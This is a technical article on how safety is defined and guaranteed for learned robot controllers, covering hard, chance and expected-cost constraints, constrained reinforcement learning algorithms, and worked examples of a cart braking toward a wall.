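# Safety criteria and levels for learning-based robot control

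## Learned robot controllers and the problem of defining safety

Learning-based robot control uses data to obtain some or all of the rule that steers a robot, which engineers traditionally derived from the equations of the robot's motion. The data may come from a simulator, the robot's own trials or a human demonstrator, and the rule is often a neural network. Such controllers have raced drones and made four-legged robots walk, two examples given in the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026). Researchers and engineers agree that a learned controller should be safe, but they define safety differently. They may mean that the average penalty for violating the robot's limits is low, that violations are rare, that violations are impossible, or that the robot can always return to a safe state.

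### States, commands and policies

A cart that rolls along a straight track towards a wall is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The cart's state is the set of numbers that describes its situation at one moment: its distance d from the wall, in metres, and its speed v towards the wall, in metres per second. The command is whatever the controller can choose, here how hard to brake or accelerate. Control engineers also call it the input, and reinforcement learning researchers call it the action. A disturbance is an influence on the motion that the controller does not choose, such as a slope in the floor. Schoellig and colleagues write the relation between them as

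xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ),

where xₖ is the state at time step k, uₖ the command and wₖ the disturbance. The function f, the dynamics, yields the next state. A dynamics model is an approximation of f that someone has written down or that an algorithm has fitted to data.

A policy, or controller, is a rule π that turns the measured state into a command, u = π(x). A constraint is a function g(x, u) that must stay at or below zero. For the cart, we can use g = −d, which is positive only if the cart is past the face of the wall. On real robots, state measurements are noisy and often incomplete, a problem that much of the literature sets aside.

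What the robot should achieve enters as a reward, a number r(x, u) for each step. A cart that has to dock at the wall might earn more the sooner it arrives and lose a great deal if it hits. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

E[ Σ γᵏ r(xₖ, uₖ) ],

by trying commands and observing what follows. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. States, commands, rewards, the discount and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process. It describes the same system as the equation for f, in the notation of a different community.

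### Model-driven and data-driven control

Control theory has traditionally started from a model. Braking at a constant rate a brings the cart from speed v to rest in v/a seconds, at an average speed of v/2, so it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. With brakes that give 2 m/s², a cart moving at 4 m/s needs 4 m. An engineer who trusts this model can write the policy in one line (brake fully before the stopping distance exceeds the distance left) and prove with school algebra that the cart never hits the wall.

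Two older branches of control theory deal with inexact models. Adaptive control assumes that the engineer knows the form of the equations but not some number in them, and adjusts the controller as the robot runs. Robust control uses a single fixed controller that must work for every disturbance within stated bounds. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that tries to give control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers a common language, point out that designing for the worst case usually reduces performance. For example, if the engineer cautiously assumes that the cart brakes at only 1 m/s², the calculated stopping distance at 4 m/s doubles to 8 m, and the cart drives slowly where it could have gone faster.

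Data-driven control in its purest form uses no model of the system. Model-free reinforcement learning, for example, adjusts the parameters of a policy according to the rewards it collects. This makes it usable on machines whose motion is hard to describe with equations. It needs very little prior knowledge but a great deal of data. Schoellig and colleagues' overview of method families lists its guarantees as "none intrinsic".

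Most current work lies somewhere between these poles. Control engineers have fitted models to measurements for decades, and model-based reinforcement learning fits a dynamics model and uses it to plan or to generate extra training data. Brunke and colleagues represent this mixture by splitting the true dynamics into a part the engineer knows beforehand and a part the algorithm must learn. For a robot carrying a parcel, the known part might be the mechanics of the empty robot, and the learned part the effect of a load with an unknown mass distribution.

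### What learning does to a guarantee

A safety guarantee states that the constraints hold if the dynamics lie within certain bounds and the controller is a certain function. Learning makes the condition on the dynamics harder to establish because part of f is now an estimate from finite data. The estimate tends to be good near states the robot has visited and may be poor elsewhere. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes a further problem, compounding error, in which accuracy falls with every predicted step because the algorithm feeds each imperfect prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next.

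Exploration poses a different problem because it affects the robot before there is a finished controller to certify. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a standard exercise in which a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. They train the cart with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each command will eventually bring. The algorithm sends a random command with probability ε, regardless of these estimates. Performance sometimes gets worse during training, but without random commands the algorithm might never discover better ones.

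A single random command can make a crash unavoidable for the cart heading for the wall. At 4 m/s and 4.2 m from the wall, full braking still stops it with 20 cm to spare. If the algorithm instead lets it coast for a tenth of a second, the cart covers 40 cm and the remaining 3.8 m is too short. The algorithm receives the penalty only when the cart hits the wall, so it needs repeated trials to work out which earlier command caused the crash. Thomas and colleagues note that model-free algorithms typically have to commit some violations before they learn to avoid them. Those violations do no damage in a simulator, but a physical cart may not survive many crashes.

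Engineers can inspect every parameter of a neural network and still be unable to say how a robot will behave when the network controls it in a feedback loop, where each command changes the state that determines the next command. The robot is stable if it stays near a resting point and eventually settles there. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result that deciding whether such a system is stable is NP-hard in general, even when the network has only one neuron. This means that no known method solves every case, including the worst, in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, though many particular systems are tractable.

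Testing cannot cover every state, because each test run follows one trajectory and the possible states form a continuum. Verification tools therefore check whole regions at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that takes a box of states and a property written as an expression that must stay positive. It encloses every operation in the expression between linear bounds and combines these into a lower bound for the whole expression. If that bound is positive throughout the box, the property holds for every state in it. If not, the verifier splits the box and checks the pieces, tens of thousands of them in parallel on a graphics processor.

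The looseness of such bounds can accumulate over many time steps, which limits what current tools can prove. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compared six tools on twelve benchmark problems with two to twelve state variables. The required property holds in eight of the problems, and the paper's own tool, the most successful of the six, certified it in six of those eight. No tool produced a result for a quadrotor with twelve state variables over fifty steps, or for a spacecraft docking problem with only four, so the number of variables is not the only difficulty. An inconclusive run proves neither that the controller is safe nor that it is unsafe.

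### The cart three metres from the wall

Suppose now that the cart is 3 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, with brakes that can decelerate it at up to 2 m/s². It violates no constraint, since the 3 m of floor ahead of it is free, but it needs 4 m to stop. If it brakes fully now, it hits the wall one second later at 2 m/s, and braking less would make the impact harder. It could have avoided the crash only by braking fully at least a quarter of a second earlier, when it was 4 m or more from the wall.

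The absence of a current violation is therefore weak evidence that a robot is safe, although it is the easiest condition to check because it only requires measuring d. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) regard the gap between present and future violations as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Their example is a car approaching stopped traffic, where accelerating causes no immediate collision but may make one unavoidable.

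Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of commands leads to one. Research on robot motion planning has an older term for much the same idea, "inevitable collision state", which *Inevitable collision states* defines for both fixed and moving obstacles. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, analyzes a model nearly identical to the cart, a point mass with limited braking force, and shows that the region in front of an obstacle where a collision is inevitable grows with the square of the speed. The cart's state is irrecoverable when v² is greater than 4d.

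Few robots have such a simple formula for the region of inevitable collision. LaValle gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave of winding corridors. If the plane cannot avoid a collision once it is inside, the region includes every state in the cave and every state outside from which the pilot can no longer avoid entering.

Both the stopping distance and the formula depend on the model's figure of 2 m/s². Someone read that figure off a data sheet or estimated it from trials, perhaps on a dry floor with an empty cart. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains that once the unsafe states are listed, the dynamics alone determine which other states are irrecoverable. An engineer can usually list the unsafe states, but identifying the irrecoverable ones requires knowledge of the dynamics, which a learning robot lacks. Whether we know the brakes well enough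 therefore depends on the evidence behind the model, and the answer can change even if the cart doesn't move.

The table gives the answers for a cart moving at 4 m/s, first with the assumed brakes and then with brakes a quarter weaker.

| Distance from wall | Violation now? | Can it stop at 2 m/s²? | Can it stop at 1.5 m/s²? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | No | No, it needs 4 m | No, it needs 5.3 m |
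| 5 m | No | Yes, with 1 m to spare | No, it needs 5.3 m |
| 6 m | No | Yes, with 2 m to spare | Yes, with 0.7 m to spare |

The model predicts that the cart at 5 m will stop with a comfortable margin, but on a slippery floor it crashes. A few test stops beforehand would have revealed the problem. Delay has a similar effect. If the brakes take a quarter of a second to engage, the cart travels another metre before it starts to slow, and the margin is gone. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) includes assumptions about both braking and delay in its safety conditions for moving obstacles. An obstacle with a reaction time of at most τ, braking of at least b and a top speed of V needs a distance of up to τV + V²/(2b) to stop. The proof covers only obstacles that respect those bounds.

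### Who answers the question

The main camps start from different parts of the cart's predicament, though many researchers work in more than one camp. Reinforcement learning researchers commonly assign a cost to violations and train the policy to keep the expected total low. Control theorists want proof that the robot will never enter a state like the one at 3 m. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) expresses their usual complaint, that learned controllers often lack formal guarantees and can behave unsafely both in training and in use. Other researchers focus on whether the robot can recover. The robot in *Leave no Trace* (2017) has a learned reset policy, and the method treats a state as irreversible when repeated attempts to return to a set of safe states have failed. Researchers who focus on uncertainty worry most about the brakes, and hold that a robot should act cautiously where it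 has little data. Brunke and colleagues sum up this concern as "knowing what is not known", and they also grade constraint satisfaction as encouraged, probable or guaranteed. Industrial safety engineers begin with the hazard and prefer to place certified protection outside the learned controller. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) comes close to their position by requiring any safety claim to define the hazard, state who or what may override the robot, and include evidence from the conditions in which the robot will learn and work.

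## Three levels of constraint satisfaction

Brunke and colleagues attach a formula to each of their three grades of constraint satisfaction. The formulas describe a run of finitely many steps with one or more constraints gⱼ, which may depend on the disturbance as well as on the state and the command. The strongest grade, Safety Level III, is a hard constraint:

gⱼ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 for every step k and every constraint j.

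One violation refutes a claim to Level III, provided that the conditions the claim assumes were in force. Safety Level II is a chance constraint:

Pr[ gⱼ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 ] ≥ pⱼ for every step k and every constraint j,

where the engineer chooses pⱼ between 0 and 1. At pⱼ = 1 the requirement becomes Level III. Safety Level I only encourages the robot to satisfy its constraints, either through a penalty on violations or through a budget for their expected total.

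### Penalties and budgets

The penalty version relaxes the hard constraint to gⱼ ≤ εⱼ, where the slack εⱼ ≥ 0 is the size of the permitted violation. An optimization algorithm chooses the slacks together with the commands, and the objective includes a penalty that is zero only if every slack is zero. Schoellig and colleagues give the typical penalty as λ₁ Σⱼ εⱼ + λ₂ Σⱼ εⱼ².

A large enough linear penalty can prevent violations that a quadratic penalty only reduces. Suppose that a line on the floor one metre from the wall marks where the cart should stop, and that each metre past the line improves the cart's objective by 5 units. With a purely quadratic penalty of 10ε², where ε is the overshoot in metres, the best plan overshoots by 25 cm, because the penalty for the first few centimetres is close to zero. Doubling the weight halves the overshoot, but no finite weight removes it. With a linear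 penalty of 10ε, the penalty for each centimetre is twice the improvement, so the best plan stops at the line. In convex problems, where any local optimum is also the global one, a large enough linear weight λ₁ makes the penalty exact, meaning that the relaxed problem has the same solution as the hard-constrained one whenever the latter has a solution.

Slack is most useful when no solution satisfies the constraint, as in the cart's irrecoverable state 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s. An algorithm with a hard constraint returns no command in that state. With slack and a heavy enough penalty, it returns full braking, which limits the predicted overshoot to 1 m.

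The budget version of Level I limits an expected total over the run:

E[ Σₖ gⱼ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ] ≤ dⱼ.

Safe steps can offset unsafe ones in this sum as written, because g is negative whenever the constraint holds with a margin. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a cost between 0 and 1, and note that their analysis requires a nonnegative cost. If the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, the expected total is the expected number of unsafe steps per run. A reinforcement learning problem with a limit on the expected total cost is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

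### One robot at several levels

In practice, one system often combines different levels. Brunke and colleagues note that limits on commands are typically hard, while limits on states may be soft. A controller sets its own commands and can cut off any value above the limit, but the state also depends on dynamics that may not be known exactly. The cart might have a hard limit on its brake command, a chance constraint on touching the wall and a penalty for crossing the line. The level can also change during a run. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter that enforces its constraint strictly as long as some command can satisfy it, and switches to a penalty when none can.

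A method reaches a level only under certain assumptions. Suppose the cart's policy always leaves enough room to stop with brakes that slow it at 1.5 m/s². If the manufacturer guarantees at least that much braking on any floor the cart will drive on, the policy is at Level III with respect to the wall. If an engineer has estimated from test stops a 99% probability that the brakes are this good, the same policy is at Level II. Without any evidence about the brakes, we can say only that the policy encourages safety.

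The methods that Brunke and colleagues review also reach different levels. One family of controllers repeatedly plans ahead while narrowing down the robot's unknown parameters. It achieves Level III if the noise stays within known bounds, and an extension to random noise achieves Level II. Other controllers use a Gaussian process, a model that attaches an uncertainty to each of its predictions. They aim for Level II, but the approximations that let them run in real time can break the probabilistic constraint. Some reinforcement learning methods block commands when a learned estimate of the risk of future failure is too high, but they stay at Level I because the estimate is not certified.

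Such assumptions are difficult to verify before a robot operates, which Brunke and colleagues list among the field's open challenges. Sometimes researchers know that an assumption fails in their own experiments. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove that their training method keeps violations of its safety constraint small with high probability if each update uses enough trial runs. They report that their experiments with a humanoid and a drone used fewer runs than the proof requires. The theorem therefore does not cover those experiments, though the results are still evidence about the method.

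### A chance per step and a chance per run

The Level II formula applies to each step separately, so a probability per step means little without the control rate and the length of the run. Mestres and colleagues train their humanoid in 10-second runs at 50 commands per second, or 500 steps per run. If each step satisfies the constraint with probability 99%, independently of the others, the chance of a run without any violation is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Their drone receives 100 commands per second, so under the same assumptions the chance over 10 seconds would be about 0.004%.

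But steps are seldom independent. A cart that is past the line now will probably still be past it a fiftieth of a second later. A 99% chance of being safe at each step is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0% to 99% of runs having no violations. Every run could have exactly five unsafe steps at random moments, or 1% of runs could be unsafe from beginning to end and the rest have no violations. Uncertainty about a fixed property such as the brakes brings the result closer to the second case, because a cart with weak brakes has them at every step.

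Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, avoid this ambiguity by defining safety for the whole run. A policy is (1 − δ)-safe if

Pr[ xₖ is in the safe set for every k ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Control engineers call this a joint chance constraint. Paternain and colleagues point out that it is stricter than an earlier definition that applied the same probability to each step.

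The union bound (Boole's inequality) connects the two kinds of probability. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep the chance of any violation in 500 steps below 1%, it is enough to keep the chance at each step below 0.002%, which means more than 99.998% safety per step. The bound holds however the steps depend on each other. It is nearly exact if they are independent, since 0.99998⁵⁰⁰ is 99.005%, but if violations come in long stretches, the per-step limit is much stricter than necessary.

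*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) presents the union bound as the traditional way to handle joint chance constraints and describes two remaining difficulties. Even if a controller that replans at every step satisfies a joint chance constraint in each plan, the probability of a violation along the robot's actual path is hard to assess, because the robot follows only the beginning of each plan. Robots that run indefinitely pose another problem, because dividing a 1% risk equally among infinitely many steps allows no risk at any step. The paper describes computing policies for this case without conservative approximations as an open challenge.

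### From expected cost to probability

Policies that meet the same budget on expected cost can behave very differently. For example, two policies might both average one step past the line per 500-step run. A steady policy takes the cart past the line for exactly one step in every run. An erratic policy has no violations in 99% of runs but leaves the cart past the line for 100 steps, or two seconds, in the remaining 1%.

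| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected unsafe steps per run | 1 | 1 |
| Average share of steps that are safe | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Runs without a violation | 0% | 99% |

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a budget of one expected unsafe step per run, a policy can satisfy the constraint even if every run contains a violation. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain object to CMDPs for this reason in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), arguing that even a single collision is unacceptable in driving.

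A small enough budget does limit the probability of a violation. Let M be the number of unsafe steps in a run. It is zero in a clean run and at least 1 in any other, so a variable that equals 1 for runs with a violation and 0 for clean runs is never larger than M. Averaging both over all runs gives

Pr[ M ≥ 1 ] ≤ E[ M ].

If the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most δ, the probability of any violation during the run is also at most δ. A Level I constraint with this bound therefore implies Level II in the stronger, per-run sense. For δ = 1%, the limit is an expected 0.01 unsafe steps per run, a hundredth of the expected number under the steady and erratic policies.

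Paternain and colleagues used this conversion because the expected number of unsafe steps is a sum over steps, like the total reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can handle it. The probability of a run with no unsafe steps is not such a sum, but Chen and colleagues derived a formula for how it changes with the policy's parameters, so it can be optimized directly. Mestres and colleagues found that optimizing it directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse, and used a converted cost in their experiments.

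The conversion is useful only if some policy can meet the budget. Paternain and colleagues show that this is possible if some policy keeps a fraction 1 − δ/n of all runs free of unsafe steps, where n is the number of steps per run. With δ = 1% and 500 steps, that is 99.998% of runs. Even if the other 0.002% were unsafe at every step, the average would be 0.01 unsafe steps per run, which meets the budget.

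Discounting weakens the result, because violations late in a run then count for less. Mestres and colleagues work out by how much. If the budget shrinks in proportion to the discounted weights of the steps, the bound on the probability of a violation rises from δ to κδ, where

κ = (1/n) Σ γ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to n − 1.

For 500 steps and δ = 1%, κδ is about 1.3% at a discount factor of 0.999 but about 30% at 0.99. A policy could reach the 30% by violating the constraint only at the last step, which has less than a hundredth of the first step's weight. Dividing the budget by κ restores the original guarantee.

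The converse fails because a low probability of violation does not limit how long a violation lasts. The erratic policy is 99% safe per run, but it averages one unsafe step per run, a hundred times the budget that would guarantee 99% safety. In general, a policy that violates the constraint in a fraction δ of runs can average up to nδ unsafe steps. A designer who uses the conversion may therefore reject a policy that meets the per-run requirement and earns more reward. Chen and colleagues bound the lost reward by λδ(n − 1)/n, where λ is the rate at which reward would rise if the designer relaxed the budget. The loss is small if the constraint is easy to satisfy. The proof assumes that the policy's parameters can represent any policy.

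The converse does hold in one common case, when each run ends at the first violation, as in the cart-pole benchmark of Brunke and colleagues. M can then only be 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability of a violation. The same is true of our cart if a run ends when the cart hits the wall.

### Other ways to write the constraint

Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations from the reinforcement learning literature. Some limit an average over runs, and others require the constraint to hold with probability 1 ("almost surely"). The table applies each formulation to the cart and the line and lists the closest of the three levels.

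| Formulation | Requirement for the cart | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The average cost of a run stays within a budget | I |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | The average number of steps past the line, discounted if desired, stays within a budget | I |
| Joint chance constraint | The chance of crossing the line at any time in a run stays below a limit | II, per run |
| Expected cost at each step | The average cost at each step stays below that step's limit | I or II |
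| Almost-sure total cost | No run exceeds its total budget | None |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | No step in any run exceeds the limit | III |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limit | No step in any run exceeds the limit for that step | III |

A constraint on the expected cost at each step can belong to either of two levels, depending on how the cost is defined. If the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, its expected value is the probability that the step is unsafe, so a limit of 1% is a Level II constraint requiring each step to be safe with at least 99% probability. If the cost grows with the distance past the safety boundary, the constraint limits only an average. An almost-sure limit on the total cost matches none of the levels. With a budget of ten unsafe steps, it is a hard guarantee that no run will contain more than ten, but every run may contain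 ten.

Some of these formulations are special cases of others. Wachi and colleagues turn a limit on a total into a limit on each step by tracking the remaining budget. If the cart may spend ten steps past the line and has spent seven, three remain. The total stays within its limit exactly when no step uses more than the remaining budget. An almost-sure limit on the total thus becomes a special case of an almost-sure limit on each step that can change from step to step, and a limit on the expected total becomes a special case of a limit on the expected cost at each step. Wachi and colleagues consider limits on single steps easier to handle than limits on totals, both in theory and in practice. They also note that almost-sure constraints usually give more safety but less reward than constraints on averages.

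*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists another cumulative constraint, which limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget. This constraint can reverse the ranking of the two policies above. If the budget allows up to ten unsafe steps per run, the steady policy stays within it in every run and the erratic policy in only 99% of runs, although the erratic policy has far more runs with no unsafe steps. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies the discounted version and lets the policy depend on the run's history as well as the current state, because the constraint applies to the whole trajectory.

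### Severity, recovery and learning

The formulas for Levels II and III depend only on whether g is above zero, so a cart that touches the wall at 0.1 m/s counts the same as one that hits it at 2 m/s. Level I can distinguish them because a penalty or cost can grow with the speed of the impact. A higher level therefore does not capture everything that a lower one does. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic. It considers soft constraints appropriate where the limit expresses a preference or where the robot can recover, such as after slightly exceeding a speed limit.

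Chance constraints also do not specify what happens in unsafe runs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows that an optimal controller may cause violations because unsafe runs have a low cost. In one of the paper's simulated environments, the standard formulation gave an average cost of 0.96 for unsafe runs and 16.38 for safe runs. The paper's alternative optimizes only the cost of safe runs, which removes this incentive. In the same environment, it gave an average cost of 6.85 for unsafe runs and 16.23 for safe runs.

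None of the levels requires the robot to be able to recover. A run that starts in the cart's irrecoverable state satisfies Level III if it ends after half a second, before the crash. Guaranteeing safety after the run ends requires something more, such as a set of states that the robot can always remain in. Gu and colleagues include recoverability among several competing definitions of safety, and their version requires that the robot be able to reach each state it visits from any other. Wachi and colleagues mention the ability to return to a safe starting state but leave it out of their comparison.

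The formulas also apply to one policy at a time, whereas learning produces a succession of policies. The final policy may be at Level III even though the robot crashed many times during training. Wachi and colleagues therefore record separately whether an algorithm guarantees safety during training and whether it does so after it has converged. They list eighteen algorithms that learn by acting under a budget on expected total cost, only one of which guarantees safety during training. Seven of the eight algorithms they list for a fixed limit that must hold almost surely at each step have this guarantee.

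## The case for limiting expected cost

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning usually settle for Safety Level I, a limit on expected cost, because they can train complex robots to meet it without deriving equations of motion. A one-line formula gives the cart's stopping distance, but a humanoid's motion is harder to model because it has many joints and the forces on it change abruptly whenever a foot lands. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) describes control based on equations of motion as effective for relatively simple robots in predictable surroundings, but hard to apply as the robot and its environment become more complicated.

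The researchers' algorithms are model-free and add only a cost signal to the usual reward. However, the walking and flying robots described below learned in simulators, which contain detailed dynamics models even if the algorithm never uses the equations. The researchers' other main argument is that a separate cost budget is easier to choose than a penalty weight inside the reward.

### Budgets and penalty weights

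In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer expresses each goal as a weighted reward term. Kim and colleagues report that controllers for legged robots often need ten or more terms, and that tuning them often takes several months. They turned most of these terms into constraints, which left three reward terms and eleven constraints. They then trained controllers in simulation for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing 11 to 135 kg, and changed only one reward weight from robot to robot. They also adapted some of the constraint limits, but these have physical units, so an engineer can see without training a controller that a foot clearance of 7 cm suits a large robot and is too high for a small one. The limits on joint speed and torque came straight from the robots' description files.

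In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed that a robot's behavior can depend heavily on the fixed weight given to a safety penalty. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot maximized its reward but accumulated very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

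A good penalty weight can still work about as well as a constraint. In a squatting task for a humanoid, Mestres and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning with a well-chosen penalty was similar to their constrained method in safety and performance. They argue, however, that the right weight depends heavily on the task and that it is unclear how to choose it beforehand. If so, constraints mainly save engineering work, and a patient designer might reach an equally safe policy with penalties.

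Choosing a limit sometimes requires a search too. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited the energy that a small humanoid uses while walking. They tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J and chose 60 J as the best compromise between saving energy and staying stable. That limit is at least easy to interpret, because 60 J over a 24-second run is an average of 2.5 W. When they instead penalized energy use in the reward, low penalty weights barely reduced consumption and high ones made the robot fall.

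### The multiplier as a price

The task is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where R(π) and C(π) are the expected total reward and cost under policy π, and d is the budget. Both totals are usually discounted, and a robot with several kinds of violation has a separate cost and budget for each. Lagrangian methods remove the constraint by subtracting a charge for exceeding the budget:

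L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, works like a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected reward and cost.
2. Change the policy slightly in a direction that increases R − λC.
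3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where the learning rate η sets how fast the price moves.

Suppose that the cart may spend an average of one step per run past the line, that the multiplier λ is 0.5 and that η is 0.1. If the current policy averages four steps past the line, λ rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.8. The next policy update can then reduce reward by up to 0.8 units for each expected step past the line that it avoids, up from 0.5. If the resulting policy averages only half a step, λ falls to 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.75. λ stops changing when the policy averages exactly one step past the line, or when λ has fallen to zero because the best policy stays within the limit even without a penalty.

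PPO-Lagrangian, one of the most widely used Lagrangian methods, updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that discourages large policy changes in a single update. The method changes only how PPO calculates what counts as an improvement, so it requires little new code.

The main technical objection to Lagrangian methods is that the multiplier lags behind the policy. While the cart brakes well before the line, the multiplier falls. If the policy then discovers a faster approach, the cart may keep crossing the line for many updates before the multiplier is high enough to stop it. Achiam and colleagues saw this with a four-legged robot, which roughly met its cost limit until it learned to run at around the 350th update, when its costs rose sharply. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler simulated robot within its cost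 limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized the usual update as integral control, which corrects a machine according to its accumulated error. They added terms for the current excess and its rate of change, as in the PID controllers common in industry, and these damped the oscillations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that oscillations and frequent violations persist with PID updates. Their update, which draws on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), reduced violations by up to 74%.

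Oscillations matter less if only the final policy will control a physical robot. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, multiplier learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 all brought the energy cost to about 60 J after some initial fluctuation. Kim and colleagues do not consider safe exploration important for a robot that learns in simulation.

### Keeping every policy near its budget

Achiam and colleagues developed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep the intermediate policies close to the budget as well. At each update, CPO predicts how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the change that most increases predicted reward while keeping predicted cost within the budget. The new policy must also stay in a trust region, the set of policies that give commands with probabilities similar to the old policy's. CPO recalculates its multipliers from scratch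 at each update, so they cannot lag. If no change in the trust region meets the budget, CPO makes one aimed only at reducing the cost.

The predictions are approximate, so Achiam and colleagues bound how far a single update can overshoot:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2ρ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ρ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change, across all states, in expected future cost if the robot follows the new policy for one command and the old one afterwards. With ρ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the settings Mestres and colleagues later used for CPO, the permitted overshoot is 1,400ε. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.07.

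CPO did much better in simulation than this worst case. For a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, it brought the cost almost directly to its limit and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. This was partly due to an extra safety margin, since in most of these tasks the algorithm also added a penalty for the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

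### Robust safe gradient flow

In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) aimed for the more demanding goal of a policy that is safe whenever training stops. Their method solves a small optimization problem at every update. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) introduced a variant of this problem and a version of the method that can reuse data from earlier policies. Mestres and colleagues (2026) extended the resulting algorithm, RSGF-RL, to chance constraints over a whole run and to the approximate estimates that PPO produces, and were the first to test it on physical robots.

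Let θ be the list of numbers that defines the policy, V₀(θ) the negative of its expected reward and V₁(θ) its expected cost minus the budget, so that a policy within its budget has V₁ ≤ 0. The gradient ∇V₁ gives the direction in which V₁ rises fastest, and its length ‖∇V₁‖ says how fast. RSGF-RL looks for the change ξ that solves

minimize ½‖ξ + ∇V₀‖² subject to αV₁ + ∇V₁·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

and then replaces θ with θ + hξ, where h is the step size and α and β are positive settings. The expression to be minimized is zero if ξ is −∇V₀, the direction in which reward rises fastest, so the method stays as close to that direction as the constraint allows. In the constraint, αV₁ is negative while the policy is under budget and provides room to move. The term ∇V₁·ξ is the predicted change in cost. The last term grows with the square of the change and makes up for the inaccuracy of that straight-line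 prediction.

For a cart whose policy has a single parameter, how late it brakes, we can solve the problem by hand. Suppose that V₁ is −0.02, that it rises by 1 for each unit of later braking, and that the reward alone would call for ξ = 0.5. With α = β = 1, the constraint is

−0.02 + ξ + ξ²/2 ≤ 0,

which allows ξ to be at most about 0.0198. The method therefore makes a change of 0.0198 and not 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the policy uses up about half of its remaining margin, and later updates bring it closer and closer to the budget without crossing it. Once V₁ reaches zero, the constraint permits only changes with a predicted reduction in cost.

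A neural network has many thousands of parameters, but the problem still has an explicit solution. The permitted changes form a ball, and RSGF-RL picks the point in it nearest to the desired change, which in practice is an ordinary PPO update. It therefore keeps the update if it satisfies the constraint and replaces it otherwise. This works like a safety filter, but it corrects changes to the policy during training instead of unsafe commands. If the ball is empty, the method moves the policy in the direction that reduces the cost fastest.

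The cart's policy never crosses its budget if the gradients are exact and the step size is small enough. A robot has to estimate them from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic. Suppose that training starts within the budget and lasts for K updates, and that the designer accepts a failure probability p for each. Then, with probability at least 1 − Kp, every policy during training satisfies V₁ ≤ c, where

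c = ζ + ε + (√m ζ′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh)).

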